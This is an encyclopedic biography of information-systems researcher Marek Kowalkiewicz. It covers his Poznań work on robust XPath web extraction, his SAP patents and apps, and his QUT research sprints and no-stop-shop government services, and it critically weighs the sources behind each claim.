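# Marek Kowalkiewicz: career from Poznań and SAP Research to the Chair in Digital Economy at QUT

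## Education in Poznań and early research on web content

Marek Kowalkiewicz is a Polish-Australian researcher in information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. He is Professor and Chair in Digital Economy at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) business school in Brisbane. His book *The Economy of Algorithms* (2024) is about software that acts and makes decisions for people and firms. His first research problem was how a program can keep finding the same content on a web page after the page has changed. He later spent about eight years at SAP, the German business software company, before taking up the chair at QUT.

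- 2002: master's degree in business information systems, Poznań
- 2002 to 2006: post in the university's Department of Information Systems, alongside doctoral research
- 2006: research fellow at Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing; doctorate in November
- 2007 to 2012: SAP Research, Australia
- 2012 to 2014: research manager at SAP, Singapore
- 2014 to 2015: senior director at SAP, Palo Alto, California
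- since 2015: Chair in Digital Economy, QUT

Other people documented Kowalkiewicz's years in Poznań, in sources such as a university notice of his doctoral defence and the proceedings of three conferences. Information about his jobs in industry usually comes from Kowalkiewicz himself. QUT's *Professor Marek Kowalkiewicz* and SAPinsider's *Marek Kowalkiewicz*, an author page on a site for users of SAP software, share most of their wording, and the SAPinsider page still describes the 2024 book as forthcoming. They look like two versions of one biography that he supplied, so their agreement proves little. Neither gives years for his posts at Microsoft and SAP. The years in the list come from secondary biographies and are less reliable than the date of his doctorate.

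### Degrees and dissertation

Kowalkiewicz took his master's degree at what was then the Poznań University of Economics, in 2002 according to QUT. In *AI-Driven Digital Transformation*, the Poznań University of Economics and Business announced that he would open its 2024/2025 academic year with a lecture called "Generative Curiosity". The university mentioned that he had taken both his degrees there and had worked in the Department of Information Systems, but it did not give his rank or the year of his master's. Some English biographies list him as an assistant professor from 2002 to 2006, which is an odd title for someone still writing a doctorate and may be a loose translation of a junior Polish post.

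Kowalkiewicz defended his PhD dissertation on 30 November 2006 and passed summa cum laude, according to *PhD thesis defense of Marek Kowalkiewicz* (2006), a notice on his department's site at Poznań University of Economics and Business. A later Poznań dissertation, Flejter's *Semi-Automatic Web Information Extraction* (2011), lists the original title as *Ekstrakcja i agregacja informacji dla potrzeb podmiotów gospodarczych*. Some English versions translate the last two words as "economic entities" and others as "business entities". The second reads more naturally, because *podmiot gospodarczy* is an ordinary Polish term for a firm or trader.

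Flejter's introduction gives the Poznań group's reasoning for why firms would need to extract content from websites. A company wants its suppliers' catalogues, its competitors' prices and its customers' reviews. Much of this is openly available on the web, but it is scattered across sites that all look different and change quickly, and collecting it by hand is slow. Flejter cites Kowalkiewicz's dissertation twice, when comparing extraction systems and when setting out his own extraction rules, and thanks Kowalkiewicz for research they had done together.

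Kowalkiewicz published the technical side of the work with three co-authors. Witold Abramowicz was a professor in Poznań and later supervised Flejter. Tomasz Kaczmarek was finishing his own doctorate there in 2006, on extracting data from the "deep web", the databases behind search forms. Maria Orlowska worked at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, where Kowalkiewicz would later hold his chair.

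### Two ways to point at part of a page

A browser treats a web page as a tree. The document is the root, the body is below it, and the body contains blocks of headings, paragraphs, tables and pictures. An XPath expression identifies one part of the page by its place in this tree. It lists the elements on the path to that part and, where several of the same kind are side by side, specifies which one to take.

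Suppose the front page of a portal has three blocks, for news, sport and weather, each with a heading and one paragraph, and a user wants the weather paragraph every morning. An absolute path starts from the root:

`/html/body/div[3]/p[1]`

That means the first paragraph of the third block in the body. A relative path starts from a landmark, which Kowalkiewicz and his co-authors called an anchor node or reference element. Here the landmark is the heading with the text "Weather", and the path from it is short:

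`following-sibling::p[1]`

In other words, take the first paragraph after the heading, at the same level of the tree.

Now the portal adds an advertisement in a new block at the top. News moves to second place, sport to third and weather to fourth. The absolute path still leads to the third block, so the user gets the sport paragraph, and the program raises no error because it has found a paragraph there. The relative path still works because the heading "Weather" has moved down with its paragraph.

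A relative path can also break. If an editor renames the heading "Forecast", the program can't find its starting point. If a designer wraps the paragraph in a table, the paragraph is no longer beside the heading and the short path misses it. Changes elsewhere on the page don't affect a relative path, but an absolute path can break after either kind of change. Another argument for relative paths was that visitors find the weather by looking for the word "Weather" rather than by counting blocks, so designers tend to keep a heading close to the content it describes.

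### The 2006 experiment

In *Robust Web Content Extraction*, a two-page paper for the 2006 World Wide Web Conference, Kowalkiewicz, Orlowska and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They conceded that the answer seemed intuitive, but they found no earlier measurement of useful size. The closest study, by Mari Abe and Masahiro Hori in 2003, had used documents from only four websites.

Kowalkiewicz and colleagues drew news sites and general portals at random from Google Directory, a catalogue of websites that Google then ran, and collected the archived copies of each from all of 2004. Three people who had not helped build the extraction system wrote the queries, five absolute and five relative for each site. They saw only the first copy of each site from 2004, so they could not know how it would change. The researchers then ran every query on all the later copies.

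They defined the robustness of a query as the percentage of copies from which it extracted the right block over the year. Averaging the queries of one kind gave a score for each site, and the overall score weighted each site by its number of archived copies:

R = Σ(nₛ × rₛ) / Σnₛ

Here rₛ is the average score on site s and nₛ is the number of copies of that site. A site with fifty copies therefore counted five times as much as a site with ten. They ran almost 4,000 queries in 70 groups, each group following one block of content through successive copies.

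| | Absolute paths | Relative paths |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 47% | 76% |
| Sites without a complete change of layout | below 75% | above 95% |

Over a full year, absolute paths failed more than half the time and relative paths about a quarter of the time. Relative paths did at least as well as absolute paths in 68 of the 70 groups. A path's length did not correlate significantly with its robustness, which surprised the team, since one might expect each extra step to add another place where the path can break.

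Whenever an absolute path failed, it was because the structure of the page had changed, and many of these paths, once broken, stayed broken for the rest of the year. Relative paths failed mostly because the program could not find the landmark, and they often recovered a few copies later. Kowalkiewicz and colleagues attributed the recoveries to small edits by site operators, such as a heading that was changed and later restored. A person must therefore rewrite a broken absolute path, but it may be better to wait a little before rewriting a relative one.

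The 95% figure excludes sites whose layout changed "dramatically", which the team defined intuitively as a complete change of layout. They gave no criterion that other researchers could use to make the same distinction, and they didn't report how many sites fell into each group. Users also most want protection from redesigns, so 76% is the fairer number for someone who needs a rule to last a year.

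The 4,000 queries also overstate the sample size. Runs of one query on thirty copies of the same page mostly succeed or fail together, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of blocks, 70, or to the number of sites that held them. The paper does not give the number of sites, but at five blocks per site there would be about fourteen. Its conclusion uses the word "proved", but the paper reports no significance test for the difference between the two methods. The direction of the result is hard to doubt, because the two methods tied or differed in the same direction in 68 of the 70 groups. The size of the gap could well be different on another set of sites.

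The experiment was also limited to news pages and portals from 2004, and the method relied on a page's content being in its HTML. Five years after the experiment, Flejter argued that sites built with frames, JavaScript and background server requests posed a new research problem that no earlier extraction system had addressed.

### myPortal and later work on robust extraction

The experiment came out of a working system. *Towards More Personalized Web* (Kowalkiewicz, Orlowska and colleagues, 2006), a longer paper for a conference on web research in the Asia-Pacific region, had presented the extraction and aggregation method. In September 2006, *myPortal* (Kowalkiewicz, Kaczmarek and Abramowicz, 2006) presented the application in Seoul at VLDB, one of the main database conferences.

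myPortal let people assemble a personal front page from pieces of other people's sites. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Integror*, the department's page on the project behind it, describes the procedure: two mouse clicks on a page create an extraction rule for a block, and the user then arranges the extracted blocks into one view. The rules are relative paths. A user could put the weather from one portal beside the headlines from another without seeing any XPath, and the rules would survive most small changes to the sources. The department calls the method "highly resilient to changes", which is the builders' own verdict, though the 2006 figures give it some support.

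According to the same page, the group still wanted software that could detect good landmarks automatically, resolve conflicts between two addresses for the same object, and address objects by their visual position on a web page. It had meanwhile combined relative paths with recorded browsing to make a second tool, DWDI (Deep Web Data Integration), which could click through a site and fill in its forms before extracting anything. Kaczmarek's dissertation was in this area.

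Researchers elsewhere took up the problem and found stronger methods. They usually call an extraction rule a wrapper and say it breaks when it stops working. In *Robust web extraction*, Dalvi and colleagues (2009) used successive copies of real pages to model each change to a page's tree as a series of small edits, and used the model to choose better wrappers. Two years later, Parameswaran, Dalvi and colleagues reported in *Optimal Schemes for Robust Web Extraction* that wrappers built without regard to robustness in a large system at Yahoo lasted two months on average, and one in fifty broke every day.

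Parameswaran and colleagues cite both the XPath experiment and the myPortal paper, in one sentence with two other studies, as evidence that people had widely noticed breakage, but they did not build on the landmark method. Their program stores the old page with the wanted element marked. When a new version arrives, it works out which insertions, deletions and relabellings could have turned the old tree into the new one, and follows the marked element through them. Because the program uses the whole page as the landmark, one renamed heading matters much less. On pages from the film database IMDB, comparing each archived copy with the next, full paths from the root failed about 15% of the time, the more robust XPath rules of the 2009 paper about 5%, and the new methods less than 1%. These figures are not comparable with the 47% and 76% from 2006, because the earlier test held a rule fixed for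 up to a year, while this one moved forward one copy at a time.

Later research still used landmarks. In *Robust and Noise Resistant Wrapper Induction*, Furche, Guo and colleagues (2016) wrote software that chooses them automatically, one of the tasks on the Poznań list. One of their rules finds a film's director by looking for a block that begins with "Director:" and then for an element inside it that the site's own code labels as a name. They followed more than 100 pages through six years of archived copies and found the automatic rules as robust as rules written by people. Many of the automatic rules worked for hundreds of days, and some for thousands.

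Absolute paths are also still used, mostly for convenience. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022), from the neighbouring field of software testing, describes them as common and very fragile. It gives the example of YouTube's menu, where the "History" item moved from third place to fifth, which is enough to break a path that counts positions.

By 2026, language models had begun to write the extraction rules. *Web Price Extraction* (2026), a review of methods for collecting prices, describes systems that need a model only once, to produce a sequence of XPath steps that ordinary code can then run on thousands of pages. According to the review, fixed rules still work well only on sites with stable structures. In *Co-Scraper* (2026), the model first looks for unique attributes and meaningful class names, then falls back on matching text and relative paths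 from a stable parent element. This fallback resembles what the Poznań volunteers did by hand, although nothing indicates that its designers took it from them. Testing has also changed. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from live pages, uses facts that stayed the same while the page around them changed, such as the title of a library item whose page had a different structure in 2018 than in 2025.

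### Microsoft Research Asia

Kowalkiewicz went to Beijing as a research fellow at Microsoft Research Asia before he defended his dissertation. QUT and SAPinsider both list the fellowship in nearly the same words, but neither gives a date or describes the work.

According to online biographical accounts, he developed a location detection system for Windows Live Spaces, Microsoft's blogging service at the time, and the function was later added to blog search. The accounts cite the SAPinsider profile, which does not mention Windows Live Spaces. The claim is plausible, since identifying places in loosely structured blog pages is closely related to his doctoral problem, but no independent source confirms it. The fellowship was short, and in 2007 he moved to Australia to join SAP Research.

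## Research and innovation work at SAP, 2007 to 2015

SAP sells software that businesses use for payroll, purchasing, accounting and other everyday operations. Its global technology research unit, SAP Research, built prototypes with universities, public agencies and customers, hoping that some would become products.

Kowalkiewicz joined the unit in Australia in 2007, as a senior researcher and development expert according to secondary biographies. By 2011 he was a research architect, the title given in Inside SAP's trade-press report *Australian innovation wins the 2011 TechEd Demo Jam*. His own profiles also list a period as Global Research Program Lead. According to the biographies, this programme dealt with user experience and he set up its team.

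His early work at SAP was on business process models, which are formal descriptions of the steps an organisation takes to complete a piece of work.

### Linking a process to its goal

*Linking Business Goals to Process Models in Semantic Business Process Modeling*, a seven-page conference paper by Markovic and Kowalkiewicz (2008), addressed the link between process models and a company's goals. A model of invoice approval, for example, can describe every step correctly without showing what the approval is for. In his Karlsruhe dissertation, *Semantic Business Process Modeling*, Markovic (2010) criticised analysts for often looking at processes in isolation from a company's strategy and goals. He also criticised the popular modelling tools, which gave little guidance, offered little reuse of earlier models and often could not find errors in what a model meant.

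"Semantic" here means that the parts of a model refer to an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them. In an ordinary diagram, a goal is at most a note in someone's own words. If one analyst writes "pay suppliers on time" and another "prompt settlement", a program can't match the two. If both analysts link their diagrams to one defined goal, the program can match them by following the links.

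Suppose a firm wants to pay every supplier within 30 days, as part of a larger goal of keeping good terms with suppliers. To process an invoice, staff register it, compare it with the order, get a manager's approval and release the payment. An analyst links this process to the 30-day goal. A manager who then searches for processes that help keep good terms with suppliers will find the invoice process, because the 30-day goal is part of the larger one. The links can also reveal a goal that no process supports. If the firm shortens the limit to 14 days, managers can use the links to find the processes to review.

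Someone has to enter and update these links, which record only what a process is meant to achieve. The firm would still need the dates on its invoices to check whether it pays within 30 days. Markovic's later framework also covered company policies and rules. According to the summary of *Semantic Business Process Modeling*, the evaluation used several real business scenarios and content from SAP Solution Composer, SAP's tool for mapping business processes.

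### A purchase order that changes during approval

Much of Kowalkiewicz's patented work is about processes that are already running. The patent *Workflow Task Re-Evaluation* (Kowalkiewicz, Baeuerle and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to handle a change without restarting the whole process.

Their example is a purchase order. Depending on its cost and the kind of product, it may need approval from a manager, a cost centre and whoever checks dangerous goods. If the buyer changed the order halfway through, the usual solution was to cancel the process and restart it, so people had to repeat approvals that the change did not affect.

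In the patented method, the software monitors certain details of the order, including the product's name, its price and the cost centre. When one of them changes, the software suspends the active tasks and restarts the process from the beginning. For each task that has already run, it checks a rule that determines whether to repeat or skip the task. Tasks that have not run follow the normal procedure. At the end, the software cancels any tasks that are still suspended.

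Suppose the price of a drum of solvent goes up after the manager and the dangerous-goods checker have both approved the order. Under the sample rules, the manager has to approve it again because the price has changed. The software skips the dangerous-goods check because that rule depends on the product's name, which hasn't changed. If the new price is high enough to need the cost centre's approval, the cost centre has to approve the order for the first time.

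The method's results depend on how well its rules are written. Kowalkiewicz and his co-inventors wrote that a change to a cheaper product in the same category should require no further action, but their sample rule for the manager applies to any price change, including a cut.

The group dealt with some harder cases in a later SAP patent, *Method and system to effectuate recovery for dynamic workflows*. The designer labels each task "once", "always" or "rule based", and the software goes back only as far as the earliest task that the change affects. Before going back, it checks whether the change is still possible. For example, a buyer can't overwrite an order that has already gone to a supplier unless the supplier is able to respond.

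The later patent also covers a check on the labels. If one task calculates a total and another uses it, repeating only the calculation leaves the second task with the old total. The inventors call this a "lost update", and their editor checks for combinations of labels that would cause it before the process runs.

### How many patents?

According to his profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, Kowalkiewicz "holds fifteen patents". Patent Leaderboard, which compiles US patent records, lists eight, granted between January 2013 and January 2018. He is a co-inventor on all eight, but SAP owns them.

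A list of thirteen patents also circulates in online biographies, but it mixes granted patents with applications, which patent offices publish before deciding whether to grant them. At the end of a US patent number, B2 marks a granted patent and A1 a published application.

| Entries in the list of thirteen | Number | Outcome in the US records |
|---|---|---|
| Granted US patents (B2) | 5 | Granted in 2013 and 2014 |
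| US applications (A1) | 5 | Three led to patents with the same titles, in 2014, 2015 and 2018 |
| European applications (A1) | 3 | All three have close US counterparts among the eight patents |

The European application by Lu, Kowalkiewicz and colleagues (2011), for instance, covers the recovery method with the three labels, so that invention appears on the list twice. Some of the dates are also wrong. The list gives 11 June 2009 as the issue date of the purchase-order patent, but that is when the application was published. SAP filed the application on 7 December 2007, and the US patent office granted the patent on 23 April 2013.

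Fifteen may be a fair count of filings, or it may include patents from other countries. For granted US patents the number is eight.

### BNE Traffic and AUS Traffic

SAP's first app in Apple's App Store was BNE Traffic, an iPhone app that covered only Brisbane. Elliott (2009), in *SAP's First Official iPhone Application*, and Dukes, in *First SAP iPhone app released*, both identified it as the company's first official one. In June 2010, SAP announced AUS Traffic, an app from the same research group that covered Brisbane and Sydney (SAP, 2010). Some biographies mistakenly call AUS Traffic SAP's first app in the store.

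BNE Traffic collected Twitter messages tagged #bnetraffic. SAP's text-analysis software identified the places they mentioned, and the app marked them with pins on a Google map. A message about an accident on Gympie Road, for example, would add a pin there. The task resembled Kowalkiewicz's doctoral work, which also involved extracting usable facts from text written for human readers. The researchers said they built the app in three days and then spent three months getting the authorisations to release it.

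The App Store description advertised information from "hundreds of users". But in a comment under *Twitter and Text Analysis to Help You Surf Through Traffic* (Elliott, 2009), a project member who signed as "Marek" wrote that most of the messages came from the road authority, and that other people's messages made up about 30% of what the app displayed. Dukes had reported that the app used GPS data from phones, but according to the comment, drivers only had to name the place in their message. The app had passed 4,000 downloads after six weeks.

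The dates cast doubt on the biographies' further claim that AUS Traffic led to SAP's move into mobile apps and its partnership with Apple. When the first reports on BNE Traffic appeared, SAP had already demonstrated an iPhone app for viewing company data, BusinessObjects Explorer, in a conference keynote and was about to release it. SAP and Apple announced their partnership in May 2016, after Kowalkiewicz had left SAP. The traffic apps may have helped interest people inside SAP in the iPhone, but nothing from the time connects them to the agreement with Apple.

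### InnoBoard and the Demo Jam contests

At Demo Jam, a contest at SAP's TechEd conference for developers, finalists had six minutes on stage to show something they had built. Kowalkiewicz and his colleague Alexander Dreiling entered in Berlin in 2010. They pointed a mobile device at printed QR codes, and the device overlaid information on the picture. Elliott (2010) reported in *Demo Jam Analytics at SAP TechEd Berlin* that they reached the final three. They lost to a team whose demonstration involved a digital pen, paper and beer.

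He won in Las Vegas on 13 September 2011 with InnoBoard, a mobile application that used a smartphone and a projector to turn any wall or whiteboard into an electronic whiteboard. People in different places could work on it together and save the results in StreamWork, SAP's collaboration software. Kowalkiewicz led the project and presented it for the Brisbane team. Inside SAP reported that it was one of six finalists from 200 submissions, and that the Australian logistics company Linfox was testing it for planning projects and mapping work across several sites. The report came too early to include any results. The tool had previously been called Holodeck, and biographies say it later became IdeaWall.

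One of the previous year's winners thought the team deserved the prize but disliked what the contest had become. In *DemoJam* (2011), a post on SAP's community site, he argued that people who built things in their own time could hardly compete with SAP staff who had worked on a project for months as part of their jobs. InnoBoard is a good example. He had seen an impressive version at the start of the year, when it still had few uses, and the researchers had kept developing it until September. Several readers agreed with his argument, although an SAP employee replied that some staff also built their entries at home.

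Three University of Queensland students, Mike Brand, David Harper and Thomas Nelson, won the contest in Bangalore that October, though some biographies count it as a second win for Kowalkiewicz. Their entry, GlobeMaster, was a large trackball with a globe projected onto it, which they had made for a class. When a user spun the globe and stopped it at a country, information about that country appeared around the edges. According to the University of Queensland's *UQ students win first prize at international software conference* (2011), Kowalkiewicz saw GlobeMaster at a student exhibition and suggested adding SAP data and entering the contest.

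He was also involved in InnoJam, a series of events where teams had about 30 hours to build a prototype with new SAP technology. According to his biographies, he led the series worldwide. It began at TechEd in Berlin in 2010, according to SAP's description of the format. Luck's *2011 SAP InnoJam winner announced at SAUG Summit* covered the first Australian event, held in Sydney in July 2011. The winners built a tool that forecast the success of new products from employees' opinions and social media, and earned a place on the Demo Jam stage in Las Vegas.

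### The Singapore laboratory

Kowalkiewicz moved to Singapore as a research manager. According to the biographies, he did so in April 2012 and was responsible for SAP's work with outside developers in the region. He also created the company's first machine learning laboratory, according to the same biographies, but this claim is harder to support.

SAP's research centre in Singapore already existed when he arrived. Teo (2012) mentions the centre's research partnerships with local universities in a government speech from 16 January, *Mr Teo Ser Luck at the Launch of SAP Research Centre*. In December SAP officially opened the centre under a new name, the SAP Next Business and Technology Research Centre. It had about 30 staff, according to Inside SAP's *SAP opens regional R&D headquarters in Singapore*. SAP (2012) called it the company's largest research location in Asia Pacific and said it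 studied social business networks and the "real-time intelligent economy".

The centre's director, Steve Lee, said in an interview with Anjum (2017), *SAP chooses Singapore for its global Innovation Centre for Machine Learning*, that its early research was on speech, text and computer vision, and that the team had "fully focused" on machine learning from the beginning of 2016. SAP opened the machine learning centre in November 2016, more than a year after Kowalkiewicz left the company. Its staff had grown to about 95 by then.

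Kowalkiewicz describes himself on SAPinsider and at QUT as founding research manager of SAP's machine learning lab in Singapore. His profile at The Conversation lists him as research manager of SAP's largest research lab in Asia, which fits the 2012 announcement better. Both descriptions can be true, because speech recognition and computer vision rely heavily on machine learning, and a manager who built up that team could reasonably say he had founded the later lab. Neither of the first two profiles describes the machine learning lab as SAP's first. The biographies cite SAP's *Welcome to Machine Learning Lab* for that claim, but that page describes a software platform of the same name, which SAP released as open source in 2020.

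His own projects in Singapore are poorly documented. The Singapore Economic Development Board describes one product from the machine learning team there, a program that sorts customers' service requests and sends them to the right employee, but the description dates from after his time there.

### Palo Alto and d-kom

In 2014 Kowalkiewicz became Senior Director, Products and Innovation, in Palo Alto. According to the biographies, his main tasks there were directing the content and strategy of d-kom, SAP's Development Kick-Off Meeting, and setting up workshops where SAP developers could try 3D printing, robotics and virtual reality.

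At d-kom, SAP managers told the company's developers about its plans for the year. Outside guests had to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Cenens (2013) in *What happens at DKOM stays at DKOM*. This confidentiality may be why so little public material exists on who organised the event. According to one biography, Kowalkiewicz "designed and launched" the annual event for more than 25,000 people. He may have launched a new format, but the event was older. Cenens had attended in Germany in 2013 and listed other meetings in France, Israel, San Jose and Istanbul. SAP (2016) reported the same figure of 25,000 for the following January's meeting, when Kowalkiewicz was already at QUT. About 6,200 of them came to Mannheim in person.

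The biographies also list him as an SAP Mentor from 2013 to 2018. Mentors were members of the SAP community who passed on its views to the company and gave feedback on products. Most represented customers, partners or consultants, so he was an unusual choice as an SAP employee. If the dates are right, he kept the role for about three years after he left SAP.

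## The Chair in Digital Economy at QUT

Kowalkiewicz left Palo Alto in 2015 to take up the Chair in Digital Economy at QUT in Brisbane. Brisbane Marketing, the city council's economic development company, had called for the chair in its 2012 Digital Brisbane strategy, according to QUT Centre for the Digital Economy's *Partner with us*. The company wanted research that would help small businesses and guide larger ones.

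### Four sponsors

A chair of this kind is a professorship that a sponsor, usually a single company, funds for a fixed period. QUT, the Queensland Government, Brisbane Marketing and the accounting and consulting firm PwC founded this one together and agreed on a five-year term. The "PwC Chair in Digital Economy" was launched on 23 April (QUT, 2015). Robert Perrons, an associate professor, was acting chair at the time, so Kowalkiewicz probably started later in the year.

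The partners funded the chair jointly, but neither the launch notice nor *Five Years of the CDE*, the QUT Chair in Digital Economy's review of the whole term, states how much each contributed. QUT also provided a dedicated team room. *Managing the “Fuzzy Front End” of Open Digital Service Innovation* (Tate, Bongiovanni and colleagues, 2018) reports that the partners gave thousands of hours of staff time, including that of senior civil servants. PwC worked with the chair on an executive course in innovation, which more than 700 people from government attended.

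The chair began with a team of three and had 12 staff at its peak. More than 80 people worked with it over the five years. It attracted three times as much research money as forecast, although the review doesn't give the forecast figure. Much of the review is praise from the partners, who had reason to know the work well but also funded it. The government was also a major client.

### From chair to research centre

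Kowalkiewicz also led a QUT research theme called "Embracing the Digital Age", from 2016 to 2019 according to secondary biographies. Two speaker notes confirm the role, one on the page for his QUT talk *Creativity not required* (2017) and one from the International Council on Archives. The notes share most of their wording, and neither describes the theme's projects.

In January 2020, as the sponsored term was ending, QUT turned the chair's operation into a permanent research centre, the Centre for the Digital Economy. An older QUT profile names Kowalkiewicz as its founding director. According to the biographies, QUT merged the centre in 2022 with the Centre for Future Enterprise, which did very similar work. The two already had close ties through Michael Rosemann, director of the Centre for Future Enterprise, who had sat on the chair's steering committee from the beginning and had written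 reports with Kowalkiewicz.

At the merged centre, Kowalkiewicz took charge of research on the "algorithmic enterprise". His publisher, Simon & Schuster, calls him head of QUT's Algorithmic Enterprise group. The subject is close to those of his book and his 2020 paper on software that shops for people. He kept the title of chair after the sponsorship ended, and QUT still listed him as chair in its School of Management in June 2026.

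### How a research sprint works

The chair's best-known product is a way of organising research. Tate and her co-authors, including Kowalkiewicz and the designer Peter Townson, developed it for what management researchers call the "fuzzy front end" of innovation, the time between noticing a need and committing serious money to a solution. Governments are bad at this stage. After a series of expensive IT failures, many adopted strict tendering rules that require an agency to specify what it wants before it can pay anyone to find out what would work.

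A research sprint is a short project in which academics, designers and staff from a partner organisation work on one problem in the same room. Bongiovanni, Kowalkiewicz and Townson described the steps in *We solve problems in 30 days through research sprints* (The Conversation, 2023) and wrote a handbook chapter on the method.

1. The team defines the problem with the partner and collects data on what users need.
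2. Researchers and partner staff propose solutions together and choose the best. Most of the academic research comes in here.
3. They build prototypes and try them on the people who would use them.
4. The partner takes the solution away to implement.

The QUT team modelled its method on Google's "design sprint", in which a team builds and tests a prototype in five days. It found five days too short for rigorous work and settled on 30, "not a day shorter, not a day longer". Other accounts give different lengths. In the 2018 paper, a sprint takes 10 working days, with preparation before and a handover period after. *Research Innovation Sprints*, the Good Design Awards page for a Gold award the method won, describes six weeks in three equal phases: before, during and after the core sprint.

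The figures are consistent if the 30 days are working days. Six weeks contain 30 working days, and the two-week core contains 10, the length given in 2018. If so, the intensive part has hardly changed, and the later figure also includes the preparation and follow-up.

### Opening a café in Queensland

The first sprints were part of a Queensland Government plan to offer its services through one digital "one-stop shop". The team began with more than 2,000 services from 20 agencies. It removed those that only gave information, simple transactions such as booking a camping spot, and specialised services with few users. That left 21 problems, made up of 96 dealings between citizens and government. The team started with three problems and later expanded to ten.

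One of the early sprints was about starting a café. The team interviewed prospective café owners about their goals, their difficulties and their opinion of the existing process. The main problem was that owners had to visit several agencies. The team designed a single online space that put all the agencies and steps in a clear order, and produced mock-ups and page sketches of it.

It also produced data models in JSON, a plain-text format that people can read and most software can process. When an owner enters the café's name and address for one agency, another agency's system that uses the same format can read those details, so the owner doesn't have to enter them again.

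Besides a shared format, this requires a reliable way for the agencies to identify the owner and permission to pass the details on, and Queensland lacked much of that infrastructure. The team chose to proceed as if it existed and to record what each prototype assumed. Tate and colleagues argued that solving every integration problem first would be slow and expensive, and might produce infrastructure that the new services didn't need. The approach is a reasonable way to find out whether a service is worth building, but it can't show that the agencies are able to share the data, and many earlier attempts at joined-up government had failed because agencies couldn't.

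According to the 2023 article, a sprint produced the first version of the Queensland Government's Business Launchpad, a service for people starting or running a small business. It seems to have grown out of the café project, though neither account connects the two.

### Do the results last?

The team's main evidence for the method is how often partners have used what came out of it.

| Account | Work covered | Result |
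|---|---|---|
| Tate and colleagues, 2018 | Early public-service sprints | About a third of prototypes moved to later stages |
| The Conversation, 2023 | About 40 sprints | 63% implemented or being implemented |
| Good Design Awards | Work with almost 50 organisations | 54% implemented |

The two later percentages may be compatible, because the 63% includes solutions that partners were still working on and the 54% may not. The newest sprints could also have lowered the rate, because partners need time to build solutions.

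All three figures appear to come from the team, which has not published a list of sprints with their outcomes. Implementation is also a modest test of the method, because a department may launch a website that few people use or carry out a plan it would have adopted anyway. Tate and colleagues call the method "demonstrably effective", but their evaluation consists mainly of a table that matches each known obstacle to the feature of the method meant to remove it. The partners kept paying when they could have stopped, which is better evidence that the method is effective.

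Queensland State Archives reported in October 2018 that it was working with the chair and PwC to commercialise the solution from its sprint. According to The Conversation, the team also worked with one of the banks behind the Digital Fraud Reporting Exchange and helped write the Queensland Government's Digital Economy Strategy during a sprint.

Bongiovanni, Kowalkiewicz and Townson largely accept the objection that nobody can do rigorous research in 30 days. They write that academic research often takes time, and that in some situations expecting results in 30 days is "a pipe dream". They recommend sprints for two parts of a longer process. At the "first mile", young researchers use a sprint to learn which problems matter to organisations. At the "last mile", where the team does most of its commercial work, a sprint turns mature research into something a partner can use.

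The reply works well for the last mile, where the slow part of the research is already done, but less well for the solution itself. Thirty days are enough to watch people try a prototype and to discard a bad idea, but the early sprints took on problems the size of reducing homelessness or keeping small firms in business. Learning whether a new service does either would take a study that continued long after the sprint.

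The first-mile version has continued as a training programme. QUT reported that 38 graduate researchers in eight teams took part in 2023, working on sustainability problems set by outside organisations. The 2023 article argues that every research student should do a sprint, and that universities should reward successful work with industry with promotion and research money, as they do journal papers.

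### From one-stop shop to no-stop shop

Café owners who use a one-stop shop still have to apply. Kowalkiewicz's most theoretical work at QUT was about removing the application. He presented a first version with Hendrik Scholta of the University of Münster and two QUT colleagues in *From One-Stop-Shop to No-Stop-Shop* (Scholta, Mertens and colleagues, 2017). The journal version, *From one-stop shop to no-stop shop* (Scholta, Mertens and colleagues, 2019), has Jörg Becker of Münster as its fourth author.

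It is a stage model that describes how governments might improve their services step by step. Older models of this type ended at the one-stop shop, where a citizen deals with a single office or website but still has to ask for the service and fill in a form. The new model adds two stages, first the limited no-stop shop and then the no-stop shop. In a no-stop shop, the government identifies that someone is entitled to a service and provides it without the citizen having to do anything.

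A government moves through the stages along three dimensions:

- integration of data collection, or how far agencies gather information together instead of each using its own form
- integration of data storage, or how far they can draw on the same records
- purpose of data use, or what they do with a record once they have it

Austria's family allowance is a working example. *A public value based method to select services for a no-stop shop* (2022), a later paper from the Münster group by Scholta, Halsbenning and Becker, describes the steps. After a birth, the hospital informs the registration authority. The data goes to the central registry at the interior ministry, then to the finance ministry, and then to the responsible tax office, which decides whether to grant the allowance and informs the parents.

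In terms of the model, the hospital's notice replaces the form, the authorities pass one record along, and a record made to register a birth also starts a payment. The service began on 1 May 2015, according to the Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Automatic Family Allowances without Application*, so it predates the model and can't be a result of it. The ministry expects it to affect about 80,000 families a year and to save citizens 39,000 hours, or roughly half an hour per family.

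For the 2017 version, Scholta and colleagues applied the model to one real case and discussed it with researchers and government employees. The 2019 article compares the model with practice in Austria, Estonia and an Australian state. Three cases can show that the categories fit what governments do, but they are too few to establish that governments have to pass through the stages in this order. They also can't show whether the last stage is best for every service.

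### Consent and privacy

A no-stop shop works only if the government already knows a lot about people and is allowed to use that information for a new purpose. The 2022 paper acknowledges that authorities deliver the service without the citizen's explicit consent, which some people may experience as dictation. It also notes that mistakes are more serious, because someone may receive a service that they never asked for and don't want. It recommends safeguards including a right to opt out, openness about how authorities use data, and secure storage.

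Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis who teaches at Harvard, discussed the 2019 article in *The Problem With One-Stop Government* and urged governments to move in its direction as fast as they could. But he also warned of a related problem, which is that a service can do harm when it acts on a wrong prediction about someone. A guess that a family is about to need help is much less certain than a recorded birth.

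The technical design can reduce some of the risk. According to Digital Austria's *Once-only principle*, Austrian authorities exchange the data through an interface rather than keeping it all in one central store, so a single break-in should expose less. The design doesn't address consent, since the parents still don't start the transfer.

The Queensland sprints had taken a different approach, in which citizens would choose what agencies could share about them. That choice can be limited. In the team's own example, a parent who asks for help with childcare costs may have to let the agency check the child's immunisation record, and may lose the support by refusing. The team also wanted a homeless person to be able to look for help without giving a name. A no-stop shop cannot help that person, because it can only find people the government can identify.

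This matters for fairness. In principle, everyone entitled to a benefit gets it, including people who have never heard of it. But anyone missing from the records still has to apply, and Scholta and colleagues note that these people may be the neediest. Austria's automatic allowance applies to children born in the country, so a family that arrives with a baby would presumably have to apply.

### Government 5.0

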